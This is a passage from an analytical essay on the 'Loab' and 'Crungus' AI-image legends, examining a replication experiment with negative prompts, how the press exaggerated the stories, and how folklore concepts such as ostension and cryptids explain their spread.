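| Positive description alone | Monroe's opposite | Standard quality terms | 9 of 10 | 0.245 | 0.460 |
| Negative description alone | "portrait of a woman, studio photography" | Monroe's features | 7 of 10 | 0.071 | 0.149 |
| Both | Monroe's opposite | Monroe's features | 7 of 10 | 0.287 | 0.412 |

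Fraser used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to score every pair of faces within a condition, then averaged the scores. Seven faces make 21 pairs, and nine make 36, so these are small samples.

With the negative description alone, the faces had very little in common. With both descriptions, they were more alike, and Fraser also found them distorted, with impossible proportions and what looked like exposed bone. He called these pictures "eldritch" and concluded that the two kinds of prompt reach strange regions of the latent space only when combined.

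That conclusion is too strong for the results. The positive description alone gave a similarity of 0.245. Adding the negative one raised it by only 0.042 and lowered the similarity of the most similar pair. Nearly all the resemblance seems to have come from describing a particular kind of woman. For comparison, Fraser later used the finished add-on to make portraits that he regards as showing one stable identity, and their average similarity was 0.447.

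He also didn't run the neutral prompt, "portrait of a woman", without a description of Monroe in the negative box. That prompt is vague enough to produce ten different women on its own, so the score of 0.071 may reflect how much such portraits normally vary rather than an effect of the negative prompt.

The distortion has other possible causes. Fraser's description of Monroe's opposite included "skeletal features", "sunken eyes" and "otherworldly", so he had asked for some of the strangeness. That description didn't produce the same breakdown when the negative prompt consisted of standard quality terms, which people use to discourage defects such as blur or bad anatomy. But the list of Monroe's features that Fraser prints as the later negative prompt has no such terms. If he used it exactly as printed, he removed a safeguard against deformed pictures at the same time as he began steering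 the model away from Monroe.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would be only indirect evidence about Loab. Fraser's "negative alone" condition still had a positive prompt that asked for a woman, while Swanson's prompt had no positive part. His negative prompt described a face in detail, while hers described a logo with gibberish on it. She probably also used a different program.

At most, Fraser's result is a reason to look more closely at Swanson's first pictures, because telling the generator to avoid something didn't produce one particular face in his test but apparently did in hers. Ten runs of her second prompt, scored in the same way, would have been more useful than any of his three conditions.

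### What "Loab" means to a newer model

A week after the thread, Swanson told Waite that future AIs would see everyone's pictures and memes of Loab, and "they'll start making even more Loabs". The prediction is sensible, since a model trained on enough pictures captioned "Loab" could learn her face, just as older models learned Monroe's.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of whether newer image generators have learned Loab from the internet. Ryan's attempt came too early, since any model he could have used in September 2022 had finished its training before most people had heard of her. A useful test would give the prompt "Loab" and a few other invented names of the same length to one model trained before the thread and one trained well after it. If only the newer model drew a red-cheeked woman, and only for "Loab", it would almost certainly have learned her from the internet.

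However many pictures of Loab are online, a model learns her name from them only if the accompanying text includes it. Schroeder's article in the Daily Dot describes its main picture as "AI-generated image of a woman with rosacea". A model trained on that picture and description would learn to associate the picture with rosacea, but not with the word "Loab". It might even become slightly more likely to draw a Loab-like woman when a user mentions the skin condition.

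Some image generators use a language model to rewrite a request before passing it to the image model. If the language model was trained on text about Loab, it can add "long dark hair" and "red triangular cheeks" to the prompt, and almost any image model could then draw her. A newer program may therefore produce a red-cheeked woman even if its image model was never trained on pictures of Loab. To rule out this explanation, a tester would need to see the final prompt or turn off the rewriting.

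Fraser's add-on gives a rough idea of how learning a face can affect negative prompts. He trained it on 52 selected pictures, then repeated his three conditions. With Monroe's features in the negative prompt and only the neutral portrait request in the main one, the mean similarity rose from 0.071 to 0.181. He thinks the trained face was pulling the others back towards it. However, he measured how much the pictures resembled one another, not how much they resembled Monroe, and again had only seven faces.

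Swanson's original prompt is no longer a reliable test in newer models. Many articles print "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" near a picture of Loab, so a model could have learned to connect those words with her face. If it had, a working negative weight would push the picture away from Loab. A program that ignored the "::-1", as the Hugging Face demo did, might draw her because the prompt contained those words.

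## How the press told the two stories

The press picked up the Crungus three days after Guy Kelly's post. On 21 June 2022, the popular science site IFLScience ran a story by James Felton headed "Nothing To Worry About: Dall-E Has Created A New Cryptid Named Crungus". The technology site Futurism headlined its story "AI Dreamed Up a Bizarre Nightmare Creature That Doesn't Actually Exist... We Hope". TweakTown based its story on Futurism's, and Arti followed on 23 June. On 29 June, Global Tech Outlook said AI had dragged a monster out of hell. None of these was a large general newspaper or magazine.

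Swanson posted her Loab thread on Tuesday 6 September, and PC Gamer, IGN, CNET, Vice and Forbes all covered it the next day. Schroeder's Daily Dot article and one in Rolling Stone came out on 8 September, and PetaPixel's *The Same Frightening Woman Keeps Appearing in AI Generated Images* followed on 9 September. On 12 September the art news site Artnet published Batycka (2022), *Meet 'Loab,' the Latest Example of A.I.-Generated Art Creeping Out the Internet*, and Felton (2022), again for IFLScience, asked "Why Does AI Keep Generating Images Of This (Slightly Terrifying) Woman?"

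Smithsonian Magazine, TechCrunch and New Scientist covered Loab on 13 September, followed by Dazed on the 15th, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant on the 23rd and Der Spiegel on the 25th. On 27 September, The Atlantic published Stephen Marche's essay "We're Witnessing the Birth of a New Artistic Medium", in which he used her as an example. Three weeks earlier, she had been a curiosity on gaming sites. The news agency AFP retold the story in January 2024, and the Taipei Times (2024) printed its article.

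### Many articles, one witness

| Article | Stated as fact | Mentions that the program is unnamed | Own interview with Swanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer, 7 September | "A cryptid is born" | Yes | Yes |
| Vice, 7 September | Nobody can really explain how these networks decide on a picture | Yes | Yes |
| Schroeder, 8 September | Loab is an AI-generated image that became a meme | No | Yes |
| PetaPixel, 9 September | A demon keeps appearing in pictures from image generators | No | No |
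| Felton, 12 September | One system keeps producing her | Yes | No |
| Batycka, 12 September | Artificial intelligence made her | Yes | No |
| Smithsonian Magazine, 13 September | All the pictures come from an AI art tool | Yes | No |
| Waite, 15 September | She was born in an AI's "imagination" | Yes | Yes |

None of the eight writers mentions running Swanson's prompts, asking her about seeds or showing the pictures to a named specialist. CNET's Jackson Ryan tried a generator, but only with the word "Loab". PC Gamer quoted Midjourney's founder, but he was talking about gore in general, in an interview from a few weeks earlier.

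Most of the claims in these articles go back to Swanson. PetaPixel and Batycka took their quotations from her posts. Smithsonian Magazine added remarks she had made to CNET and Rolling Stone. Felton explained the secrecy about the program in words Swanson had used to CNET. Someone who saw Loab in five magazines was getting one artist's account each time, but could easily have thought that five newsrooms had looked into the story.

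Most of the articles are more careful than their headlines. Vice asked "Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?" but qualified most of its article with "claims" and "seems". Felton's headline was about "AI", but his first sentence correctly narrowed this to "one system". Smithsonian Magazine's headline had Loab "Haunting A.I.-Generated Art", but the article attributed nearly everything and listed what nobody knew, including the exact prompts behind many of the pictures. The exception is PetaPixel, whose first sentence repeated the headline's claim and added the word "demon".

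The text of the articles also contained mistakes. Katie Wickens wrote in PC Gamer that Loab persisted even when someone asked the AI to get "as far away from the subject matter as possible". In her thread, Swanson says she used negative weights to find Loab and afterwards mixed her with other pictures, but she doesn't describe Loab persisting in the way Wickens claimed. Two days later PetaPixel wrote that Loab turns up "even when the AI is directed away from Loab's prompts", in a sentence so similar to Wickens's that it looks like a paraphrase. This is worse than getting a term wrong, because it changes the story from a face that survives being copied to one that comes back when people try to get rid of it.

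PetaPixel also described the skyline logo as a cake. Smithsonian Magazine printed the second prompt without its "::-1", so anyone who copied it would have been asking for the logo. PC Gamer quoted Swanson's guess that the cause might be a quirk of "the RAION dataset", presumably LAION, the collection of captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

Wickens may have been better placed than most to check the story. She wrote that Swanson had asked her "to keep the name of the AI secret", which suggests she knew it. If so, she could have tried the second prompt with new seeds, or at least the workaround that Swanson mentioned to CNET.

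### "Keeps appearing in AI images"

This phrase suggests that people all over the internet were finding the same woman in the pictures they generated. But Swanson had reported that the woman kept appearing in Swanson's own pictures, most of which she had made from earlier pictures of the woman.

Stealth Optional, a technology site, went furthest, writing that Loab turned up "in seemingly disconnected prompts across multiple AI art services". The prompts were connected, because Swanson put Loab into them. The press wasn't solely responsible for the claim about multiple services. Swanson told Vice that she could "confirm Loab exists in multiple image-generation AI models". She told PC Gamer only that the pattern seemed to hold for several AIs and that she hadn't experimented much with it. The two articles came out on the same day, but Vice's didn't include that caveat.

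The term "AI images" is also too broad for the thousand or so pictures in which Swanson saw Loab's influence. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* repeats a figure from Wired of around 50,000 pictures a day from Craiyon in June. Even by that figure, Swanson's thousand would equal only 2% of one day's output from one free website. The figure is probably far too low, since the engineer who ran the servers counted about 2,000 requests a minute, or 50,000 every 25 minutes.

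### "The AI created"

TweakTown wrote that an AI had "dreamt up" a demon, and PC Gamer wrote in its headline that an image generator had given birth to the "first cryptid of the latent space". Creative Bloq wrote that an AI had "painted" Loab and called her Swanson's "creation" only in quotation marks. Batycka wrote of "the program that released Loab onto the world". ScienceAlert wrote in December that Loab "wasn't made by a human artist", shortly before mentioning the hundreds of versions that Swanson had "summoned into being".

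Describing the AI as acting on its own is fairly accurate for the Crungus, because Kelly chose only a word, and the website produced and selected the nine pictures. It is less accurate for Loab, because Swanson decided at each step which picture to continue with, what to combine it with and what to post. A journalist who wrote that the AI kept returning to gore left out those decisions.

Waite asked what would happen if "the human element was removed altogether" from an internet legend, and gave Loab as the example. Yet the same article describes Swanson choosing her prompts, feeding the pictures back in and selling Loab merchandise. The Mary Sue's *A New AI Demon Has Dropped, and Her Name Is Loab* described demons lurking inside image generators. When The Mary Sue later interviewed Swanson, it introduced her as Loab's "creator", which is closer to the facts, although the headline still referred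 to a demon.

### From rosacea to blood

Swanson described the woman in the first pictures as having triangles of "rosacea(?)" on her cheeks. PetaPixel left out the question mark. Batycka's first sentence describes Loab as having "bloody cheeks". SlashGear's later article, *The Internet Is Disturbed By The First AI Cryptid*, said the second prompt produced a woman with "a face full of blood". Some of the later pictures do contain blood, but SlashGear was describing the first ones, which Smithsonian Magazine did not find particularly frightening.

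This weakens the one part of the story that should have surprised people, that a fairly ordinary face seemed to lead to gore. If the face is bloody from the start, readers would expect gore in the later pictures too.

Smithsonian Magazine quotes Rolling Stone on two critics. One accused Swanson of "stigmatizing disability", and the other thought the link between Loab's face and horror reflected how people treat those they find unattractive. Swanson answered that people were right to criticise the AI, which had "made an association it shouldn't have". She was unhappy with people who mocked the first pictures, since to her Loab looked like "an average person", just very sad. She told Der Spiegel that if the model combined Loab with violence, this was a social bias in its data.

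Swanson and her critics argued about what the association meant, but nobody had tested whether it existed. None of the reporters seems to have asked whether other faces gave similar results.

The gore also became more regular as the story was retold. In September 2022 Swanson told Waite that it was "not uncommon" for Loab to appear injured. In the AFP story that the Taipei Times printed, Loab "always" appears in a macabre and bloody world. The word "always" is not part of a quotation, so it could be AFP's rather than Swanson's. The account evidently no longer included the pictures of Loab with a Pride flag and as Kirby.

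### Whose AI was it?

The Crungus reports made a simpler mistake, about whose program it was. Felton's first headline credited OpenAI's DALL-E and Arti's credited Google, but the program was Boris Dayma's. *Craiyon Dreams*, Al-Sibai's interview with Dayma for Futurism, reports that OpenAI asked him to change the program's name, which suggests that journalists weren't the only people confusing it with DALL-E.

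Arti's article correctly names DALL-E Mini and Craiyon in its first paragraph, so the headline contradicts the text. Arti then asks whether AI knows something that humans don't, and cites a study in which a program identified patients' race from X-ray and CT images with about 90% accuracy. The comparison doesn't work, because researchers can calculate accuracy only if they already have the right answers, and there is no right answer to what a Crungus looks like.

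The same article does contain one useful piece of evidence, which came from Kelly rather than a reporter. Many people had told him that the program must be drawing on Krampus. He told IFLScience that he had typed in "Krampus" and got "a very different beast". This was a quick test of their explanation, and none of the eight Loab articles reports anything comparable.

### Eleven adjectives

Pfefferkorn and Sunde collected the words that nine outlets used about Loab or her pictures:

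| Outlet | Words |
|---|---|
| New Scientist | nightmarish |
| PC Gamer | horrific |
| Dazed | horrifying, demonic |
| Rolling Stone | spooky |
| TechCrunch and The Atlantic | terrifying |
| Vice | disturbing, grotesque |
| Smithsonian Magazine | unsettling |
| Artnet | creepy, macabre |

They concede that a closer reading of each article "displays more nuance" and that the writers knew Loab was data, not a demon. They attribute the wording to how easy it is to treat her as a person, or to the temptation of clickbait.

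The list is good evidence of tone, but it mixes different things. Vice called the generated images disturbing and grotesque, which is fair, since some of them show mutilated people. New Scientist used "nightmarish" in a headline about strange characters, and the article also covered the Crungus. "Macabre" was Swanson's own word, from her first post. To show that journalists found the woman herself monstrous, one would have to separate what they wrote about the first four pictures from what they wrote about the bloody ones.

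Headlines could also get stronger or weaker without new reporting. Rolling Stone's article is recorded under two headlines. One is a question about an "Apparition Haunting Our Timelines", and in the other, the scariest thing about Loab is that she "Exists At All". CNET published "Loab, the Creepy AI Art-Generated Woman, Explained" on 7 September, while Pfefferkorn and Sunde cite a piece by the same reporter, dated 11 September, in which she is "Haunting the Internet".

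### The cautious voices

New Scientist asked a specialist, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She said such pictures reflected the limitations of image generators, not a creepy property of the software. She was more worried that something so boring could start an urban legend that other people then took seriously. Her explanation is general enough to cover almost any odd picture. But she gave it a week after the thread, when the program was secret, and a careful person couldn't have said much more.

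Laurens Verhagen reached a similar view in de Volkskrant ten days later. He thought Loab showed only that people's understanding of AI is limited, not that dark creatures were hiding deep inside it. His claim was more modest than the one in Vice, that it was "practically impossible to know exactly what's going on". Nobody could trace every number in the network, but it is much easier to check whether the prompt gives the same woman in fifty runs.

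Read's newsletter, written in the week of the thread, was the most useful early piece. In it, he raised doubts about pattern-matching and passed on a geometrical explanation from Matthew Skala. If a negative prompt sends the program to the point farthest from the words, many different starting points may share the same few farthest points.

In a square, for example, the farthest point from almost any spot is one of the four corners, and all the spots in the same quarter have the same farthest corner. Two unrelated negative prompts could therefore end in the same picture. The strength of this effect depends on the shape. In a long, thin shape, nearly every prompt would lead to one of the two ends. The equivalent of a square in 1,024 dimensions has $2^{1024}$ corners, or about $10^{308}$, and two prompts would rarely share one. Nobody has shown which shape better describes the space in Swanson's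 program. The argument, like Swanson's own account of negative weights, fits VQGAN+CLIP better than a diffusion model.

Skala acknowledged that his explanation gives no reason why the shared endpoint should be Loab or why she should be unpleasant, except that whatever is there "has to look like *something*". To explain the unpleasantness, Read suggested that if the makers of a generator train it to produce attractive pictures, a negative prompt should lead towards ugly ones. That is plausible, but the first negative prompt in the thread, "Brando::-1", led to a harmless logo.

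Felton also expected a rational explanation, and he mentioned a case missing from the other articles in the table. Midjourney had been producing another recurring woman, less frightening than Loab, whom its users called "Miss Journey". A second recurring face makes Loab less mysterious. It also suggests a test, crossing Miss Journey with the glass tunnel to see whether the resulting images show her bleeding.

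### Why Loab travelled further

When Pfefferkorn and Sunde wrote their paper in early 2023, Swanson's first post had nearly 80,000 likes and 20,000 retweets and quote tweets. They list coverage in twelve outlets, from Vice to The Atlantic. They give no figures for Kelly's post, but they judge that the Crungus never held a wide audience in the same way, though it was well known in some online groups, mostly among gamers. The list of publications supports this judgment, since some of the Crungus's best coverage, in New Scientist and Der Spiegel, came in September in articles about both figures. Felton introduced Loab to his readers with "More good news, Crungus fans".

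One reason is probably timing. In June people were treating Craiyon as a toy. By September artists were arguing about their livelihoods, and a picture made with Midjourney had just won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, which both Batycka and Smithsonian Magazine mention. An editor who wanted a story on AI art that week could run one about Loab. Swanson told Schroeder that after weeks of fighting over AI art, it was nice to see people gather around something.

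Swanson's account of Loab also had a plot, with an unexpected discovery, a turn towards horror, a disappearance and a return, told in order and with quotable lines. Kelly's post about Crungus had nine pictures and a good joke, and it left little to find out except whether typing the word produced the creature, which anyone could check in a couple of minutes on a free website. Reporters could not settle Swanson's story that way because her program was secret.

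Loab's face may also have helped, because a sad woman is easier to wonder about than a hairy ogre. Pfefferkorn and Sunde put much more emphasis on her being a woman. The available evidence can't separate these explanations, because the two posts differed in almost everything, including their authors and how many followers each author started with.

### Did the press build the myth?

The press was only partly responsible for how Loab's story was told. Swanson's first post, written before any journalist had covered the subject, already included the phrases "haunts every image she touches" and "true horror story". It also included the word "discovered", which several reporters repeated without asking whether "made" would be better. Batycka's article reproduces another Swanson post from 6 September, the day before the first articles, in which she joked that she would "become the Joker" if "Loab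 truthers" were going to be a thing. Evidently people were already playing at believing in Loab, or she expected them to.

The artist continued to supply both versions of the story, and a reporter could have written either a sober article or a lurid one using only accurate quotations from her. In a tweet that Felton drily calls a clarification to the press, she wrote that she had "brought a real IRL demon to life". She told Schroeder that she was now assuring people Loab was not a demon, and also that she found it funny to have started "a satanic panic about AI". She admitted to CNET that she had embellished the creepiness.

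It is harder to tell who coined the phrase "the first cryptid of the latent space" for Loab. PC Gamer put it in quotation marks without naming a speaker, IGN credited the internet, and Batycka credited Swanson with a similar phrase. Loab was not the first in press coverage, since Felton's headline had called the Crungus a new cryptid 78 days before the earliest Loab articles.

The phrase "secret cryptid" also came from Kelly himself, as did the question of what the government knew. In the posts that Arti reproduces, he calls the figure a man, and the description of it as a demon came from TweakTown.

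The journalists' additions mostly changed the story's scope and detail. They wrote of many generators where there had been only one artist's pictures, described a skin condition as blood, and said Loab returned even when the user steered away from her. Later writers added more. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, the folklorist John Priegnitz notes that the news reports all followed the same pattern and writes that they dated Loab's first appearance on Twitter to April. Three of the articles he cites, by Schroeder, Batycka and Waite, put the discovery in April and the thread in September. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* describes her as a monster that "emerged from an early AI image generator", without mentioning an artist in that sentence.

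It is unknown how many readers believed any of it, because the 80,000 likes could have come from people who enjoyed a ghost story. In the Straight Dope thread *Help me understand "Crungus" and "Loab"*, someone asked whether it was accurate that AI had produced a "self-emerging viral entity", and someone else asked for an example of anyone saying so seriously. In *Loab and Crungus* on Hugging Face, Garrettman03 pointed out to other New Scientist readers that Loab came from a different AI than Craiyon, one the article hadn't named. On a site run by Athabasca University, a reader who bookmarked an Australian article about Loab called it a super-creepy, thought-provoking horror story and didn't care whether it was real or invented.

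## How the figures became legends

Folklorists call a story a legend when people tell it as something that might really have happened, usually recently and in the ordinary world. Listeners know that a fairy tale is made up, but they have to decide for themselves whether to believe a legend. Some believe it, some scoff and some go to investigate, and their disagreement keeps people telling the story. It has no official version, so people change it as they pass it on.

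Going to look for the figures is a form of ostension, which means acting out a legend instead of telling it. Children do it when they call Bloody Mary's name into a dark mirror. Hoaxers do it too when they press big wooden feet into the mud for Bigfoot hunters to find.

Slender Man is the best-known online case. In June 2009 Eric Knudsen posted two photographs of children on the humour forum Something Awful. He had edited a tall, faceless man into the background and added a few lines of invented testimony. Other people contributed sightings, stories and videos. These contributors knew Slender Man was invented, but in 2014 two twelve-year-old girls in Wisconsin tried to win his favour by stabbing a classmate, who survived.

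Priegnitz classes Loab with Slender Man as "reverse ostension", a term he takes from the folklorists Jeffrey Tolbert and Andrea Kitta. In ordinary ostension, the story comes first and people act it out. In reverse ostension, they have to make up both the experience and the story. Priegnitz thinks this applies even more to Loab because, he says, Slender Man began as a short story, while Loab's viewers had only some pictures and "a vague origin story". But the term suits Slender Man better than Loab, since Slender Man started as two pictures with captions, while Swanson gave her readers 19 posts with a plot. Crungus also fits much better than Loab, because Kelly posted nine pictures and a few jokes and left everything else about the creature to his followers.

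### What changed in the retelling

Hardly anyone on record firmly believed in either figure, but a legend doesn't need firm believers. Priegnitz writes that "we know that Loab is not cursed or haunted", but he leaves open whether the whole thing is a hoax and adds that, as a folklorist, he hopes it is real.

Retellings soon changed the details. Eight days after the thread, Langer (2022) called Swanson, a musician, "an AI researcher" in a company blog post, *Wednesday Weirdness*, and described her program as similar to Midjourney or DALL-E, "just more powerful". Swanson's account supports neither detail, and the program may well have been Midjourney. On 27 September, MacDonald (2022) wrote in *168. Loab is coming* that no human had created, "or even named", Loab. Swanson had named her in the first sentence of the thread, though she took the name from lettering in one of the pictures.

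In November, Boing Boing's *Who is Loab and what lesson about AI is she trying to* (2022) said that Loab "keeps appearing online". This was true because people kept posting images of her, but the wording makes it sound like her own doing. A month later, the Canberra news site Riotact (2022) transcribed the logo's lettering as "DIGITA PRINTS".

The story of Crungus changed too. The word "crungus" had been the name of a monster in a computer game since 2001, but in *Folk stories are never facts* (2023), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, a commenter credited the ogre to DALL-E and described "crungus" as a word "that has not appeared in text".

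Most of these changes make the story stranger, usually by removing a person or an ordinary origin from it. "DIGITA PRINTS" makes it more ordinary by turning gibberish into a plausible name for a copy shop. Both kinds of change could happen without anyone lying, if somebody wrote from memory or corrected what looked like a typing error. Five examples are too few to show which kind was more common.

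Retelling the story online also differed from retelling it aloud because the original thread was still available. Some of the changes persisted even though anyone could have compared the versions in a minute.

### Calling them up

Typing "crungus" into Craiyon was a form of ostension, or acting out a legend, that took little effort. Unlike the Bloody Mary ritual, it produced the promised face.

People who went looking for Loab mostly failed. Aya Data reported that DALL-E Mini produced nothing resembling her. These failures did the legend little harm, partly because Swanson had written, in a post that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, that Loab "finds everyone sooner or later" and that "you just have to know where to look." Someone who found nothing could conclude that they had looked in the wrong place.

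Jokes and merchandise introduced Loab to people who had never prompted an image generator. The Mary Sue illustrated its first article with Loab in green hair and Joker makeup, and PetaPixel's *AI Image Pioneer Behind Infamous ‘Loab’ Character Quits Industry* shows her as a character from *Avatar*. Swanson also sold merchandise, and according to Waite, somebody was apparently wearing a Loab mini skirt by mid-September. Waite compared the wearer to believers in Bigfoot and little green men, though wearing a skirt is poor evidence of belief.

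People also use pictures to tell stories about older cryptids. *Cryptid Becomings* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation on Appalachian cryptids on Instagram, examines which creatures are most popular there, how people depict them and what stories they tell through the images. Mothman is a clear favourite. People in West Virginia reported seeing him in the 1960s, long before Instagram, so a new drawing of him illustrates an existing legend. Loab, however, has only ever existed in pictures, so a new one can be a joke, fan art or another sighting, and a viewer who comes across it without the prompt can't tell which.

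### Asking GPT-3

Aya Data reports that users also asked the language model GPT-3 about Crungus and received stories that matched the creature's form and character. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far.

Aya Data wrongly claims that OpenAI's models work together and, because the AIs "talk to each other", were bound to reach the same conclusion. Craiyon was not an OpenAI model. Its website used OpenAI's CLIP to score pictures, but that sent nothing to GPT-3.

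The match more likely arose in one of two ways. The users may have described the monster in their questions, leaving GPT-3 only to elaborate. Or they may have given it only the word, and GPT-3 had learned from English text that a word like "crungus" sounds unpleasant. Aya Data doesn't give the questions, so nobody can tell which of these happened. If GPT-3 described a hairy monster in most of fifty runs that began with only "What is a Crungus?", that would mildly support the idea that the sound of the word matters, though it wouldn't show how Craiyon handled the word.

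In November 2022, the journalist Ange Lavoipierre of ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, had GPT-3 answer questions as Loab. OpenAI had gathered GPT-3's training text before anyone had heard of Loab, so the program could draw only on what Lavoipierre typed and what it had learned about how ghosts and monsters talk in fiction.

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the claim is that Swanson's generator links Loab with gore. GPT-3's answer depended on the journalist's prompt and on GPT-3's own internal settings. With those fixed, the image generator makes no difference:

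$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{the generator links Loab with gore})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{it does not})}=1$$

A ratio of 1 means the answer should not change anybody's mind, however chilling it is. Pfefferkorn and Sunde similarly note that GPT-3 has no necessary connection with the pictures, and would have none even if Swanson had used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, since each model has its own latent space. A simple control would have been to interview an invented woman with the same description but a different name, who would very probably have sounded just as haunted.

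The interview affected the legend. Pfefferkorn and Sunde think giving Loab a voice made her more familiar and more like a person. The interview was also ostension, much like holding a séance and writing down the answers.

### A ghost in a new medium

Pfefferkorn and Sunde place Loab in a long line of ghosts in new technology. In 1848, four years after the public debut of Morse code, Spiritualists in the United States began receiving messages from the dead as taps, a practice known as the "spiritual telegraph". In the 1860s, when many Americans had lost relatives in the Civil War, William Mumler claimed he could photograph spirits. He ended up in court, but occult photography lasted well into the 1930s. The closest parallel, described in one of their footnotes, is from 1953, when a father and his three children were watching television and an unknown woman's face appeared on the screen. It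 reportedly stayed there after they unplugged the set.

Like Mumler, Swanson had a method that outsiders could not inspect and explained it in the language of the science of the day. The comparison fits their audiences less well. Mumler's customers were often grieving and wanted to recognise someone they had known, but nobody who saw Loab had known her. Nine days after the thread, Swanson was also saying in print that she wasn't haunted.

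Spirit photographs also had an authority that generated pictures lack, because people knew a camera had to be pointed at something. The legend instead drew its authority from people's suspicion that the program knew something.

Pfefferkorn and Sunde explain this suspicion with "imagined affordances", a term from the communication researchers Peter Nagy and Gina Neff for abilities that people project onto a technology. Clear examples in the two stories include Kelly's joke that "the AI knows" and Aya Data's description of models comparing notes about the Crungus. Pfefferkorn and Sunde also mention Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. Some people saw Tay as a reflection of human behaviour, while others saw it as technology out of control. Reactions to Loab were divided in the same way, with some people blaming the training pictures and others speaking of a demon.

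The idea describes what people wrote, but Pfefferkorn and Sunde also use it to argue that the fixation on Loab shows society mythologising AI and fearing that it will escape human control. Their evidence is the thread, the pictures and the press coverage, with no interviews or survey. This evidence doesn't show whether people shared the thread because they were worried about AI or because it was a good ghost story. Asking a few hundred readers what they thought the program could do, and whether it frightened them, would help to separate these motives.

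Priegnitz offers a simpler account, in which people invent monsters to explain faults. His example is the gremlins that Allied airmen blamed for trouble with new aircraft in the Second World War. But the airmen had real faults to explain, whereas Craiyon was working normally when it produced the Crungus images that surprised people.

### A woman and a mother

Swanson called the figure "this woman" in the first post, and the reporters also described it as a woman. Pfefferkorn and Sunde saw a highly androgynous person with long dark hair, a scarred neck and stubble on the upper lip and jaw. They think the audience fitted an ambiguous face into the old role of the grotesque older woman. They connect Loab with the witch and with the dangerous machine-women of fiction, such as Maria in the film *Metropolis*.

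Their observation about the stubble deserves more attention than it got, but it is their judgement of one picture, just as "woman" was Swanson's. Someone could easily test both judgements by showing all four original pictures, without captions, to people who have never heard of Loab and asking them to describe what they see. If half of them said "man", that would mean the wording of the thread had led everyone else to see a woman.

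Pfefferkorn and Sunde also write that Loab came from a "failure to become Marlon Brando". Swanson hoped for Brando, but her second prompt only told the program to avoid a logo. The idea of a male star turning into a hideous woman comes from the story Swanson told about the prompts, as Pfefferkorn and Sunde partly concede when they add that Loab is technically not Brando's opposite.

Pfefferkorn and Sunde are more convincing on the pictures with children, where they object that viewers were quick to assume Loab was the killer. One picture shows her holding a child's severed head, with both mouths open in a scream, and another shows her with bloodstained arms, clutching a newborn. Several commentators called her a mother. The pictures could also show someone grieving a child's death. Swanson's own response was closer to this reading, and she found the scenes moving for "the desperation, panic,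 and sadness that they convey".

The picture doesn't show a real event, so neither reading can be right about what happened to the child. A researcher could measure which story viewers choose, and whether they choose it less often when the bloodstained figure is clearly a man.

### Red cheeks as a sign of horror

The complaint that Swanson was stigmatising disability concerns Loab's red face, which was presented as monstrous although people with rosacea have red faces too. Folklore has also made monsters of people with unusual bodies. *Michigan's Monsters*, an article on that state's legends, relates figures such as the Dog Lady of Monroe County and the Melon Heads to anxieties about bodily difference.

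Swanson replied that the AI had picked up a bias from its data. That could well be true, though nobody has tested it. Horror films and their posters often show scarred and discoloured faces, and a model trained on such pictures could learn to associate those faces with horror.

Swanson's reply also answers only half of the objection. She was not responsible for any link the generator made between this face and gore, but she did choose which pictures to show and introduce the woman with the words "true horror story". She could have presented the same results as an example of bias, which is more or less how she described them once people complained. The thread would probably have been fairer to Loab and far less popular.

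The retellings may also strengthen that bias in later models. MacDonald's post repeats the Daily Dot's description of Loab as "a woman with rosacea" directly below a paragraph that compares her to ghosts and ghouls.

### A picture without an author?

In his Atlantic essay, Stephen Marche called Loab a "form of expression that has never existed before". He thought it was unclear who her author was, and described her as an "emanation of the collective imagistic heritage, the unconscious visual mind". ScienceAlert compared her to a tronie, a type of Dutch painting in which an exaggerated face represents an idea rather than a person, but added that Loab had no human artist to explain the idea.

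This has some merit for the first four pictures. Swanson didn't ask for a woman, and the program's makers hadn't planned one. The photographers and painters whose work went into the training data contributed without knowing it. If an author has to have intended the picture, those four have no clear author.

The argument weakens with every later picture, because Swanson chose which images to combine and which results to keep. A photographer who takes a thousand frames and publishes fifty is still their author, even though no one planned the expression on a stranger's face. Journalists also had an artist to ask about Loab, and they questioned Swanson for weeks. Pfefferkorn and Sunde describe Crungus as a collaboration between Kelly and Craiyon, which is generous to Kelly, who contributed one word.

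The uncertainty can appear within a single book. Bruhn and Weinstock (2025), in the German essay collection *Generativität*, include a picture of Loab, described as a figure regarded as the first AI-generated cryptid and credited to a tweet by Steph Maj Swanson. In their introduction, the editors treat early AI pictures in general as reflecting a particular society and what it expected to see. This view is compatible with Marche's idea of a shared heritage, but it does not treat that heritage as the artist.

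Priegnitz wonders whether audiences need a human teller. His best example is Horse E-Books, a Twitter account that followers took for a machine and treated as a kind of oracle, until they learned that a person ran it. They had found meaning in the messages despite being wrong about who wrote them. The same could happen with Loab, whose effect on a reader depends little on who the author is.

Occult writers explain Loab by giving her a will of her own. MacDonald calls the prompt a "spell" that summoned her and asks whether she is a demon. The paranormal newsletter *Ghosts In The Machine* reports that online communities treated her as an entity, including as a "digital tulpa", a being that grows out of repeated thought. None of these writers proposes an observation that would show whether Loab is a demon or a face that somebody keeps feeding back into a program.

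### What to call her

Wikipedia's editors have argued on the article's talk page over whether to call Loab a "fictional character". The label can mean that no such woman exists, which everyone accepts, or that Swanson made up how the pictures came about, which she denies. The other words below also have problems. Two of them, "cursed" and "haunted", come from a distinction that Priegnitz borrows from the writer J.W. Ocker, who says a cursed object brings misfortune and a haunted one has a spirit attached.

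| Label | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional character | Swanson named her and told a story about her | Swanson says she found her and did not invent her |
| Cryptid | Outsiders can't verify the reports | The pictures exist, so there is nothing left to hunt for |
| Cursed image | Many viewers felt uneasy | Nobody has reported any misfortune |
| Haunted image | Swanson wrote that she "haunts" pictures | Swanson says she isn't really haunted |
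| Hoax | Swanson embellished the story and kept the program secret | Nobody has shown that she faked a picture |
| Work of art | Swanson chose and combined the pictures | It leaves out whatever the model contributed |

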